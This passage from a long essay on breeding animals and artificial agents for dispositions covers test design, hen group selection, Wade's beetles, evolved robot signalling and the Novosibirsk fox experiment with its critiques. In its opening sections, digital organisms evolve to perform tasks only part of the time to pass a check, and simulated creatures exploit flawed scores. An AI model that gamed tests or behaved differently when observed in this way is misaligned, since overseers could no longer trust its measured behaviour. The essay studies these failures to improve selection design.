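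He first tried to fix this by giving the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising, because organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p and afterwards gets a benefit proportional to p. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, which is the example *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* uses. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. Instead, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

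The first failure came from a visible difference between the test and normal life. The second occurred even though the settings matched, because one short test is a small sample of behaviour, and an organism that varies its behaviour will sometimes pass. Someone selecting foxes for calmness could run into both problems. If she always tests with a gloved hand before the morning feed, she may get foxes that are calm only in those conditions. If she varies the conditions but tests each fox only once, she will keep some unpredictable foxes along with the calm ones.

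Even a test in the right setting can have a pattern that makes the intended ability unnecessary. In another case from the same collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are edible. The best networks had excellent scores but ignored nearly all their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat correctly by reversing whatever had last brought it a reward. The experimenters noticed this because they looked inside the networks and found hardly any connections. Randomising the order solved the problem.

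### Hens selected by the cage

Selecting for cooperativeness or against aggression requires deciding whose score should count, because most cooperativeness, and much aggression, shows up in what happens to other individuals. The question doesn't arise for an animal kept alone.

The best-known example is laying hens, which peck one another in crowded cages, sometimes to death. Someone who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, so breeding from them can reduce the total number of eggs.

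Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, selected whole cages instead. Starting with White Leghorns in 1982, he housed the daughters of each father together and kept or rejected each family as a unit, based on the cage's overall survival and egg production. Each cage held nine birds, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. An unselected control line, with about as many breeders as the selected line, lived in single-bird cages.

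In the second generation, 68 per cent of the selected hens died within the year. By the sixth generation this had fallen to 8.8 per cent, about the same as among control hens that had no cage mates to peck them. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of this increase came from longer survival, which rose from an average of 169 days to 348 and would by itself roughly double the count. The laying rate of living hens also rose, from 52 to 68 per cent.

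The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The control hens lived alone, so the experiment didn't measure how many unselected hens would have died in group cages in the sixth generation. Some of the fall in mortality could have come from better feed or dimmer lighting over the years. Because cage mates were half-sisters, selecting the best cages also meant selecting the best families. Part of the gain in laying rate may therefore come from ordinary selection for good layers, unrelated to how hens treat each other.

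Companion papers filled part of this gap. Craig and Muir (1996) compared the selected stock, after seven generations, with the control stock and a commercial strain. They kept hens of all three stocks, with untrimmed beaks, under the same conditions at the same time, both alone and in groups of twelve. By then the selected line had also lost fewer feathers in group cages, a sign of less pecking.

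Muir never scored pecking when he chose his breeders. A hen can survive in a crowded cage because her cage mates are gentle or because she copes well with crowding and pecking. Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) started from the second explanation and expected the selected hens to react less intensely to stressors in general, and so to lay more eggs and die less often in heat and cold. A parallel study by Hester (1996) examined the hens' blood and adrenal function. Exposing hens to heat while they are housed alone is a good way to separate the two explanations, because they have no cage mates to affect the result. If selected hens still do better, selection has changed more than how they treat each other.

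### Why keeping the best layers can reduce the number of eggs

Breeders divide a hen's inherited influence on egg production into two parts. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* calls them the direct effect, on her own performance, and the associative effect, on the performance of each of her companions. If D is the first and A the second, a hen in a cage of n contributes

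T = D + (n − 1) × A

to the total. A hen that lays 10 eggs more than average but costs each of eight cage mates 2 eggs has a T of 10 − 16 = −6. Selection of individuals keeps her and selection of cages tends to reject her.

The same reasoning works for a whole population. As in the Price equation, what matters is a covariance, here between the score used for selection and T. Assume that the effects simply add up and that cage mates are unrelated. Then

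- selecting individuals on their own egg count changes average output in proportion to V_D + (n − 1) × C, where V_D is the variance of direct effects and C is the covariance between D and A;
- selecting cages on their average count changes it in proportion to V_T / n, where V_T is the variance of T.

Selecting cages never lowers output except by chance, even when the hens in a cage are unrelated, because a variance can't be negative. Selecting individuals lowers output whenever C is negative enough, and in a large cage C doesn't have to be very negative. Suppose a cage holds nine hens, V_D is 1, associative effects have a standard deviation one-fifth that of direct effects, and the correlation between the two is −0.8. C is then −0.16, and the result for individual selection is 1 − 8 × 0.16 = −0.28, so keeping the best layers makes the flock worse. V_T is 1, so the result for selecting cages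 is 1/9, or about 0.11.

Caging relatives together also helps, because a hen that harms her cage mates harms birds that carry her genes, and their aggression lowers her own score. If cage mates have relatedness r, selection on individual scores gives (1 − r) times the result for unrelated hens plus r × V_T. In the example, the result rises from −0.28 for unrelated hens to 0.04 for half-sisters (r = 0.25) and 0.36 for full sisters (r = 0.5).

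Measurements suggest that associative effects are often large. One study of laying hens, cited in *Indirect genetic effects contribute substantially to heritable variation in aggression-related traits*, estimated the total heritable variation in survival at 1.5 to 3 times the variance of the direct effects alone. A breeder who considers only how each hen's genes affect its own survival would miss a third to two-thirds of the heritable variation available for selection.

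*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an experiment that compared the two approaches directly in Japanese quail. The experimenters restricted the birds' access to food and selected two lines for weight at six weeks, one counting only direct effects and the other also counting each bird's effect on its companions. After 23 rounds, the line selected on both effects had gained 0.52 grams per round (standard error 0.25). The line selected on direct effects alone hadn't gained any weight, and its deaths had risen by 0.32 per round (standard error 0.15). Its birds had presumably become better at winning food but worse to live with, and the two changes cancelled out in the average weight. Both results are only about two standard errors from zero, so the contrast is only suggestive, though a later experiment on the same population agreed with it.

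### Beetles selected for low numbers

Hens selected as whole cages became more productive and, as far as anyone can tell, more peaceful. Group selection favours high group scores, however, and does not necessarily produce good behaviour.

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade kept flour beetles in many small populations, each founded by 16 adults, and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next generation from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control treatment each population contributed equally. After nine rounds, populations selected for high numbers averaged 178 adults and those selected for low numbers averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Wade formed his groups at random, without putting relatives together. *The prospects of selection for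 social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes that selecting individuals for the same goal had not worked.

A population can stay small because its members restrain their breeding, and biologists once believed that wild animals do this for the good of the species. Eliezer Yudkowsky's popular essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* uses Wade's experiment to show how naive this belief was. According to the essay, the beetles responded to selection for low numbers by eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae".

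In Wade's 1976 paper, adults from the low-number populations ate *fewer* eggs and larvae on average than the controls did. They matched or exceeded the controls on every trait he measured that contributes to population size, yet produced far fewer adults. Wade found the explanation when he looked at each population separately. Some had a higher rate of cannibalism than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. The low-number populations differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits he measured. He did not report that the beetles preferred female larvae.

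So the essay is right that selection for low numbers can produce cannibals, but wrong to present that as the general outcome. Some populations evolved lower fertility, which is close to what the early theorists had hoped for, although nothing suggests that the beetles were limiting their reproduction for the sake of the group. For a breeder, the more useful finding is that populations can meet a target such as "few adults" in many ways. The way a population takes may depend on the variants its founders happened to carry. A breeder who looks only at the average of several lines can miss that some have become cannibals.

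Selecting beetle populations for high numbers works against cannibalism, but selection within each population favours it, because a beetle that eats eggs gets a meal and removes competitors. *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* lists what makes selection among groups effective: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and no survivors from failed groups. These conditions are rare in nature, but a breeder can impose all of them.

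She would have plenty of precedent. Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) describes a review, co-written by Wade, that found 280 studies documenting selection at more than one level at once. The review counted only studies with direct evidence of such selection, and it acknowledges that failures probably went unpublished. The count therefore shows that group selection has worked in many kinds of organism, but not how often attempts succeed.

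### Relatedness and honesty in evolved robots

With robots, an experimenter can vary relatedness and the unit of selection independently, which is hardly possible with hens. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues did this with simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from close by. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. A small neural network controlled each robot's movements and light, and the networks evolved over 500 generations.

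The experiment tested colonies of clones and colonies of unrelated robots, selecting either the best colonies or the best individuals in each case. Useful signals evolved in clone colonies under both kinds of selection, and in unrelated colonies when selection acted on the colony. Signalling became deceptive only when unrelated robots were selected as individuals, and those colonies then collected less food. This fits the algebra of the hen cages, where either selecting groups or grouping relatives is enough for selection to act on an individual's effect on others.

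A follow-up, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009) by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, studied the competitive case. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they spent more time beside it, so blue light came to mark the food although nothing had selected for a signal. Other robots evolved to move towards the light. Space at the food was limited, so attracting others put a robot at a disadvantage, and the robots evolved to emit less light near the food. They never concealed the food completely, because the less information the light carried, the less a robot gained by hiding it, and selection eventually became too weak to remove the remaining variation.

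The experimenters selected these robots for time spent at the food in the presence of competitors, not for secrecy, but concealing its light helped a robot get more of that time. In Sober's terms there was still selection *for* concealment, so its spread wasn't a correlated response, and a forecast based on genetic correlations in the founders would have missed it. Hiding the light would have gained a robot nothing in the first generation, because no other robot was following lights yet.

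Hamilton's rule predicts that a helpful act spreads when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) describes an experiment in which simulated robots collected food items and could either keep the reward or share it with the rest of their group. Across 25 combinations of relatedness and cost-to-benefit ratio, sharing evolved where the rule predicted it and stayed rare elsewhere.

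All these experiments selected agents by a predefined score. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) used no such score. The experimenters released 2,000 agents with random neural networks onto a 100-by-100 grid where plants grew. Agents lost energy over time, gained it by eating and died when it ran out. An agent with enough energy could produce a slightly altered copy of itself. It could also give energy to a neighbour, which did not help the giver survive. The experimenters then made survival harder for young agents, for example by letting them extract less energy from each plant.

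In runs where being fed helped the young more, agents fed others more and directed a larger share of that feeding to their own offspring. The benefit of being fed accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation between runs in the (log) amount of feeding and 12 per cent in its selectivity. The researchers estimated this benefit from how much longer fed infants lived than unfed ones. This method probably overstates the benefit, because an infant with a well-fed parent nearby may also live where food is plentiful.

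They also tested what the behaviour depended on. In one set of runs, agents could no longer recognise their own offspring. In another, newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the link between benefit and feeding, and scattering the newborns weakened it more. Similarly, an engineer who reshuffles her agents into new groups every round may remove the conditions for the cooperation she wants without changing the agents or the reward.

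The kind of altruism matters too. Agents favoured their own offspring most in the runs with the most feeding, and the measure of selectivity accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the amount of feeding. Selection had produced parental care, which is a narrower disposition than cooperativeness.

### What each choice invites

Using several tests reduces the effect of each one's quirks. Suppose half the variation in a test score reflects the disposition and half reflects a quirk of the test, such as quietness, and both are fully inherited. Selecting on this one test moves the disposition and the quirk equally far. If a breeder averages four such tests with unrelated quirks and keeps the same share of animals, the disposition moves about 26 per cent further than with one test, and each quirk only about a third as far. The gain depends on the quirks being unrelated. Four tests in the same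 arena with the same observer share most of their quirks, and an animal that is used to being tested will do well in all four.

The breeder can score an outcome, such as survival, or the behaviour meant to produce it, such as not pecking. Scoring an outcome doesn't specify how it should be achieved. Lehman and colleagues describe how Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some of the creatures that evolved were tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures now did almost ten times better, but he discovered only by watching them that they were long poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

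Some outcomes can be reached by more undesirable routes than others. There are few ways for a cage of hens to survive and lay well while attacking each other, but many ways for a jar of beetles to end up with few adults. An outcome defined by an animal not doing something is especially easy to reach by accident, because illness, sluggishness and poor eyesight all reduce activity. The fear-of-human test and any score for an absence of aggression have this weakness. Requiring the animal to do something, such as approach a hand, excludes sluggish animals but may favour bold or hungry ones. Scoring behaviour rules out the undesirable routes the breeder has thought of, but only where and when she is observing, as Ofria found.

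Selecting individuals is simple and fast when animals live alone. When they share food or space, it can favour aggression, concealment and success at a neighbour's expense. Selecting whole groups removes that advantage, but it also keeps any aggressive animal whose group does well, and it reduces genetic variation. If each cage holds nine daughters of one father, a breeder who keeps ten of fifty cages has ninety hens from only ten fathers, so genetic drift will be stronger than one would expect with ninety hens.

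## Comparing with control lines: the farm foxes

A breeder who selects for a disposition will see other traits change too, and has to work out whether her selection changed them. A control line, kept under the same conditions but not selected for the disposition, can show her what would have happened without selection. In the Russian farm fox experiment, at Novosibirsk in Siberia, researchers compared foxes bred for tameness with unselected ones. Biologists still disagree about what the experiment proves, largely because of doubts about that comparison.

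### Breeding foxes for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started the experiment in 1959 to find out whether selection for tameness alone could produce the traits that Darwin had listed in domestic animals. Trut (1999), who worked with Belyaev and later took over the project, describes it in detail in *Early Canid Domestication*.

Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the foxes responded to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, while a few explored it. Belyaev bred those that reacted least fearfully to a hand in the cage.

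The test became more elaborate. From the age of one month, each pup meets an experimenter who offers it food by hand and tries to stroke it. This happens once in its cage and once in an enclosure with other pups, where it can choose whom to approach. The experimenters repeat the test monthly until the pup is six or seven months old, then put it in one of four classes:

- Class III foxes flee, or bite when someone handles them.
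- Class II foxes put up with handling but show no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wag their tails and whine.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimper for attention and lick people.

In the years before 1999, the team bred only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. The foxes lived in cages, received no training, and had only brief, timed contact with people.

The elite class first appeared in the sixth generation, at 2 per cent of the line, according to Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* in Scientific American. It reached 18 per cent by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. By then the team had bred about 45,000 foxes.

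Ordinary selection can explain this speed. In the 1960s the team swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos between females that reacted differently to people. They concluded that genes account for about 35 per cent of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions. Breeding from the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females gives an average selection intensity of 1.73. With a heritability of 0.35, the breeder's equation predicts a gain of 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or six standard deviations over ten generations. Responses usually slow down, but even half that gain would make the average fox tamer than all but about one in 700 of the founders.

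The foxes' hormones changed too. After 12 generations, the tame foxes had little more than half as much corticosteroid, a stress hormone, in their blood as a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, the level had halved again. Tame pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks for unselected pups, and their adolescent surge in stress hormones also came later. Their brains contained more serotonin, which seems to inhibit aggression. These side effects are the least surprising, because the hormones are part of how an animal reacts to a threat. Some of the difference may result from tameness itself, since a fox that isn't afraid of its keepers is under less stress.

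The visible changes made the experiment famous. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails, or jaws that didn't meet properly. Trut stresses that most of these traits were still rare, at rates from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand. Later accounts are sometimes less careful. *The domestication of the larynx*, for example, describes doglike traits as widespread in the tame line.

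### The founders came from Canadian fur farms

The experiment began with farmed foxes, although popular versions of the story start with wild ones. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had farmed foxes since the late nineteenth century. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and the females often ate their young, so the first farmers probably ended up with the descendants of unusually calm animals. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, confirms the link, since all 24 foxes sampled from the experiment carried Canadian types. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), which Trut co-wrote, also places the first captive-bred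 foxes in Atlantic Canada.

Photographs from the island show that the traits existed before the experiment. In one from 1922, Frank holds a fox in his arms. Another shows an adult Canadian fox with white patches, one floppy ear and little fear of its handler. The island's farmers had also bred foxes for white markings.

The photographs don't show how common such foxes were, and a promoter was unlikely to pose with one that bit. Kukekova (2012), a geneticist who has studied the Novosibirsk foxes for decades, writes that most farm foxes remained fearful and aggressive after a century in captivity. Belyaev's selection therefore changed behaviour a great deal, but it can't have created white patches and floppy ears from nothing.

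The Canadian history also undermines Trut's argument against another explanation, that strong selection on any trait that many genes control might disturb an animal's development and produce oddities. Trut replied that the oddities would then depend on which variants the founders carried. She suggested that Belyaev would have ended up with a completely different set if he had started with foxes from North America. His foxes did come from North America, so her reply now rests on the disputed claim that other domesticated species changed in the same ways.

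### Onset, frequency and association

Lord and colleagues propose that a trait should count as part of the domestication syndrome only if it meets three criteria:

- *Onset*: the trait appears, or at least quickly becomes more common, when selection for tameness begins.
- *Frequency*: it is significantly more common in the selected population than in the unselected one.
- *Association*: within the selected population, tamer individuals are more likely to have it.

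They found no species in which any trait met all three. For the foxes they collected these figures:

| Trait | Present on Canadian farms? | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Association with tameness in individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | Yes | 12% | 1% | No data |
| Curled tail | Unknown | 9% | 1% | No data |
| Brown mottling | Yes | 0.45% | 0.09% | No data |
| Delayed ear raising | Yes | 0.23% | 0.17% | No data |

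The original reports don't say whether any of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in ears is practically worthless as evidence, because separating 0.23 per cent from 0.17 per cent by two standard errors would take about 44,000 foxes in *each* group, roughly as many as the whole experiment had bred by 1999. A pup counted as having floppy ears if they were still down after three weeks, and in many cases they may have risen later.

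The tail figures are more striking but harder to interpret. A fox normally lets its tail hang and raises it when excited. If tame foxes get excited when people come to look at them, an observer will record more raised tails even if the tails themselves are no different. A raised tail would then be a sign of tameness and not a separate trait that changed along with it.

Lord and colleagues list no data on whether breeding season is associated with tameness, but they cite an early report from the experiment that offers related evidence. It found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that a fox that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. Stress suppresses reproduction in captive animals, so calmness itself may allow a fox to breed early.

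The association criterion is good, but a breeder should apply it in the early generations. Once three-quarters of a line belongs to the elite class, its members differ little in tameness, and even a trait with the same genetic cause would show only a weak association with it. Pooling tame and unselected foxes doesn't solve the problem, because then *every* difference between the lines looks like an association with tameness. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* tested individual dogs and found that coat pigmentation did not predict levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

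### Selection or chance?

Adam Wilkins, an evolutionary biologist who helped popularise the idea of a domestication syndrome in mammals, objected to the critique in an interview with Gizmodo. In his view, Belyaev made existing variants more common and brought them together, which is how evolution works. He is right that selection can act on traits the founders already had, and the onset criterion allows for this. The Canadian photographs therefore do not show whether selection for tameness made white patches more common.

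Lord and colleagues think chance could explain the white patches. They count three occasions when a small number of foxes founded a new population, which were the founding on Prince Edward Island, the export to Russia and the start of the experiment. The first two happened before anyone separated tame foxes from unselected ones. They could have made white patches more common on all Russian farms, but they can't explain a difference between lines that share this history. Only the founding of the experiment and the drift afterwards could have produced that difference by chance.

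A rough calculation puts a limit on the role of drift. Suppose white patches come from a variant that is unrelated to tameness and shows even in a single copy, as Trut reports for the variant that causes the foxes' white facial star. Drift makes such a variant more common in some lines and rarer in others but doesn't raise its average over many lines. If 1 per cent of foxes had it at the start, at most one line in twelve could later have it in 12 per cent of foxes, because otherwise the average would exceed 1 per cent. Trut also reports that crosses with foxes from commercial farms kept the inbreeding coefficient (the F in the drift formula) between 0.02 and 0.07, which suggests that drift within the line was modest.

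A one-in-twelve chance is still too high to dismiss, especially since the experimenters were watching many traits and would have noticed the ones that became common. The limit also depends on the starting figure of 1 per cent, which comes from the unselected foxes. If 4 per cent of the founders had white patches and the unselected population later lost most of them, the limit rises to one in three. Fur farmers choose breeding animals for their pelts, so a population that nobody selects for behaviour may still be under selection for coat colour.

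The scoring could also have been biased. Belyaev set out to test whether Darwin's traits would appear, and the people who graded the foxes could see their coats. Lord and colleagues point out that an evaluator who expects a white-faced fox to be tame may give it a better grade. White patches would then spread because foxes that had them got better grades.

A 2019 Washington Post article, which ScienceAlert republished, gathered other reactions. Kukekova said that Belyaev knew about the white spotting in his stock and never claimed it was linked to tameness. That is hard to reconcile with Trut's article, which presents the spread of the white star in tame foxes as a prediction of Belyaev's hypothesis. The biologist Lee Dugatkin, who co-wrote a book with Trut about the experiment, noted that curly tails appeared only after nine or ten generations and then became steadily more common, although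 nobody selected for them. He added that the aggressive and control lines had not developed curly tails or spotting, but the figures that Lord and colleagues collected show each trait in about 1 per cent of unselected foxes. Elinor Karlsson, a co-author of the critique, replied that such a difference doesn't prove a link with tameness, because the traits may have become common in the tame line by chance.

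Karlsson's point holds however many foxes there are. The experiment produced 45,000 foxes but only one tame line, and drift affects a whole line at once. Measuring more foxes gives a more precise estimate of how far this line differs from the control, but doesn't show how far two lines would differ by chance. Dugatkin's observation that the increase was steady is more useful, because a neutral trait should sometimes become rarer again. But drift can produce a long run in one direction, and a gradual change in scoring could do the same.

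### What the aggressive line adds

The institute later added a line that it bred for aggression. The Harvard Gazette (2021) describes three strains: tame foxes that lick people and wag their tails, foxes that react to people with defensive aggression, and foxes that nobody bred for behaviour. If a trait changes in opposite directions in the tame and aggressive lines, it is probably related to tameness. If it changes only in the tame line, as white patches seem to have done, the cause could be tameness or an accident in that line. A change in the same direction in both lines can't be a simple effect of tameness.

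Hecht, Kukekova and colleagues (2021), in *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness and aggression*, found a case of the last kind. They scanned the brains of 30 male foxes from the three populations. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than the unselected ones, in largely the same regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, amygdala and hippocampus. The tame foxes did not have smaller brains, although the domestication syndrome predicts that they would. In a network linking the prefrontal cortex and cerebellum, the way regions varied together separated the three populations in order from tame to aggressive. In another, linking the prefrontal cortex and hypothalamus, the tame and aggressive foxes resembled each other and differed from the unselected ones.

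Without the aggressive line, the researchers would probably have concluded that selection for tameness enlarges these regions. Perhaps both programmes selected for strong reactions to people, friendly in one case and hostile in the other. Alternatively, the unselected control line may be the one that changed. If three lines drift independently and by similar amounts, the control will have the highest or lowest value two times out of three, and the other two lines will then appear to have moved in the same direction.

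Comparing all three populations also helps researchers look for genes that affect tameness. Popular Science's *The genes that turn wild animals into pets* describes a 2018 study that sequenced ten foxes from each population and found 103 regions of the genome that differed most between them. Drift also separates lines, so these regions can't all be assumed to affect tameness. One region, which in people is associated with a disorder that makes them unusually outgoing, stood out in the aggressive foxes rather than the tame ones. The gene SorCS1 is a better candidate. Tame foxes had a version that the other two populations lacked, while a different version was the most common in aggressive foxes and rare in the others. The researchers also found a link between the gene and behaviour in almost 1,600 foxes.

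### Why wild relatives make poor controls

Most domesticated species have no control line, so biologists compare them with wild relatives. Wright and colleagues defend the domestication syndrome using these comparisons in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They accept much of what Lord and colleagues say about the foxes, including that there is little evidence for pleiotropy. But they consider the three criteria so strict that nearly universal features of domestic animals fail them. They think domestic animals still share a small core of traits, including smaller brains. The anthropologist Melinda Zeder, who replied to the critique in *Straw Foxes* (2020), told the Washington Post that the experiment had been "really oversold", but she also thought the critics made too much of missing studies.

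Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, argue that many comparisons used the wrong wild relative. Researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses. They compared alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Even a correctly chosen relative has kept evolving since the two populations separated. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* points out that wild animals also have a different environment and different experiences, so comparing them with domestic animals can't separate inherited differences from acquired ones.

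Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, show how misleading a wild control would have been for the foxes. They measured 73 adult skulls: 30 from the tame line, 23 from unselected farm foxes and 20 from wild foxes, nearly all trapped in eastern Canada between 1894 and 1952. They recorded the positions of 29 landmarks on each skull and calculated how far apart the groups' average shapes were.

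The distance between tame and unselected foxes was 0.0145, small but statistically significant. Wild foxes were 0.039 from the tame foxes and 0.035 from the unselected ones. Allowing for overall size, the wild foxes had about 7 per cent more room for the brain and snouts about 2 per cent longer. Both the tame and the unselected farm foxes had the smaller brain and shorter snout of the domestication syndrome, but comparing only tame and wild foxes would have made these traits look like effects of tameness. The brain volumes of the two farm groups differed by only 0.2 per cent, plus or minus about 2.4 percentage points.

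Farming evidently changed the skulls before Belyaev began his experiment, though nobody knows how. Possible causes include founder effects, unplanned selection for calmness and a different diet. The measurements also aren't precise enough to rule out very small effects of tameness. An earlier study by Trut's team found that the braincase was about 1 per cent narrower in tame foxes than in unselected ones. Kistner and colleagues found no such difference, but their margin of error for this measurement is 3 percentage points, so the two results are compatible.

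### Do tame foxes understand gestures better?

Dogs are good at using a person's pointing or gaze to find hidden food. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues tested the foxes for the same ability. Tame fox pups did as well as dog puppies and better than fox pups from the unselected line. Nobody had selected either line for this ability, so Hare and colleagues concluded that it was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression.

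The result has the same weakness as the white patches, because it compares one tame line with one unselected line. Fear could also explain it more directly. A pup that is nervous of the person may watch the exit instead of the hand, and do badly even if it could follow a gesture. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that dolphins and seals, which nobody has domesticated, can also use human gestures, and that the most successful individuals have usually spent years working with people. Tame foxes may simply learn more from each encounter because they aren't frightened.

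If so, tameness improves performance, but selection hasn't produced a new ability to read people. An experimenter could check by giving both lines a task in which the person stays just as close but a light marks the food instead of a gesture. If the unselected pups do worse at that too, the difference isn't specific to gestures.

### Setting up the lines

Most of the doubts about the foxes concern things the experimenters could have recorded or arranged at the beginning. A breeder starting now should list the traits she expects to change and measure them in all the founders before she selects any. If 1 per cent of Belyaev's founders had white patches, a rise to 12 per cent means much more than if 4 per cent did. An engineer can do better by saving exact copies of her starting agents, so that she can later measure traits she hadn't thought of.

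She should then divide the founders at random into lines and give every line the same cages, food, number of breeding animals and ratio of males to females. Mating all the lines by the same rules also guards against the changes in breeding that Gleeson and Wilson hold responsible for the domestication syndrome. The control animals should take the tameness test too, because the test involves contact with people. Whoever scores it should not know which line an animal comes from. This is difficult when one line has white faces, but a second person can score the behaviour from a sound recording, or from video that hides the coat.

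Replicate lines are the only way to see how much lines differ by chance. With three tame lines and three controls, all three tame lines would score above all three controls by chance 1 time in 20. The breeder could get a stricter test from the same six lines by keeping two tame, two control and two aggressive ones. Both tame lines would then score above both controls, and both controls above both aggressive lines, by chance only 1 time in 90. The second test works only for traits that move in opposite directions in the tame and aggressive lines. The extra grey matter in Hecht's foxes would fail it even if the effect were real, so the breeder would need more control lines to check it.

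Dividing a fixed number of animals among more lines doesn't make the comparison of averages much less precise, because each small line drifts more but the average of several drifts about as much as one large line would. The main drawback is inbreeding. If Belyaev had split his 130 foxes into six closed lines, each with 5 males and about 17 females, each line would have had only about 15 effective breeders, because so few were male. After ten generations the inbreeding coefficient would have reached 0.28, slightly more than in the offspring of a brother and sister. He could have reduced this by letting the foxes multiply for a year or two before dividing them. Bringing in outside animals also reduces inbreeding, as it did at Novosibirsk, but they may carry traits of their own, so every line should receive the same number from the same source.

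Finally, she should keep a record of every animal, including those she doesn't breed from, with its parents, all its test scores and every trait on her list. With such records from the first ten generations, anyone could check whether the foxes with white patches were tamer than their unmarked littermates. Littermates share a mother and a cage, so this comparison would also remove much of the influence of upbringing.

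## Finding out whether two traits share a cause

Suppose a breeder's tame foxes have more white patches than her control foxes. Comparing more lines would show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If she has only one tame line, she can instead cross it with a line bred for aggression, let the descendants mate at random for a few generations, and check whether the tamer animals still tend to have more white patches. Geneticists call this an intercross.

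### How an intercross works

Suppose the tame foxes carry one version of a tameness gene and a version of a coat gene that gives them white patches, while the fearful foxes carry the other version of each gene.

1. The breeder mates tame foxes with fearful ones. Each pup gets one chromosome of every pair from each line, so all the pups carry both versions of both genes.
2. She mates these pups with one another at random, ignoring behaviour and coat. Before a fox passes on one chromosome of a pair, the two exchange stretches, so the second generation inherits new mixtures.
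3. She repeats the random mating, which cuts the original chromosomes into shorter and shorter pieces.
4. She raises the last generation together, scores every animal on every trait and calculates the correlations.

If the two genes are on different chromosomes, tame foxes in the second generation are no more likely than others to have white patches. Genes on the same chromosome take longer to separate. Let c be the chance that they come apart when a parent makes an egg or sperm. If each line carried only its own version of each gene, the correlation between the two genes in generation t of the cross (from the second onwards) is

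(1 − 2c) × (1 − c)^(t − 2)

| Chance of coming apart (c) | 2nd generation | 3rd generation | 10th generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (different chromosomes) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0% (a single gene) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A three-generation cross therefore removes accidental associations between distant genes, including most of those that drift created in the two lines, but it hardly affects associations between close neighbours. If recombination separates two genes 1 per cent of the time, their correlation would take almost 70 generations to halve. In chickens, that distance is about 350,000 base pairs of DNA according to *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, which is enough room for several genes. If two traits still go together after three generations, the cause could be pleiotropy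 or close linkage, and studying more birds from the same generation won't show which.

Close linkage can easily be mistaken for pleiotropy, as the human disorder Williams–Beuren syndrome shows. People with the syndrome are unusually sociable and have distinctive faces and narrowed arteries. Most of them lack the same stretch of chromosome 7, which contains 24 genes. *WBSCR Locus* (Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues, 2025) reviews what the individual genes do. Losing the gene for elastin narrows the arteries, losing *BAZ1B* probably alters the face, and two other genes are the main candidates for the sociability. A breeder who selected for a change in one of those two would not necessarily get the facial or arterial changes.

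Pleiotropy and linkage both move the second trait, so the distinction matters little when forecasting the next few generations. It matters more later and in other populations, because linked genes eventually separate and a different stock may carry a different version of the neighbouring gene. A pleiotropic gene should have similar side effects wherever it varies.

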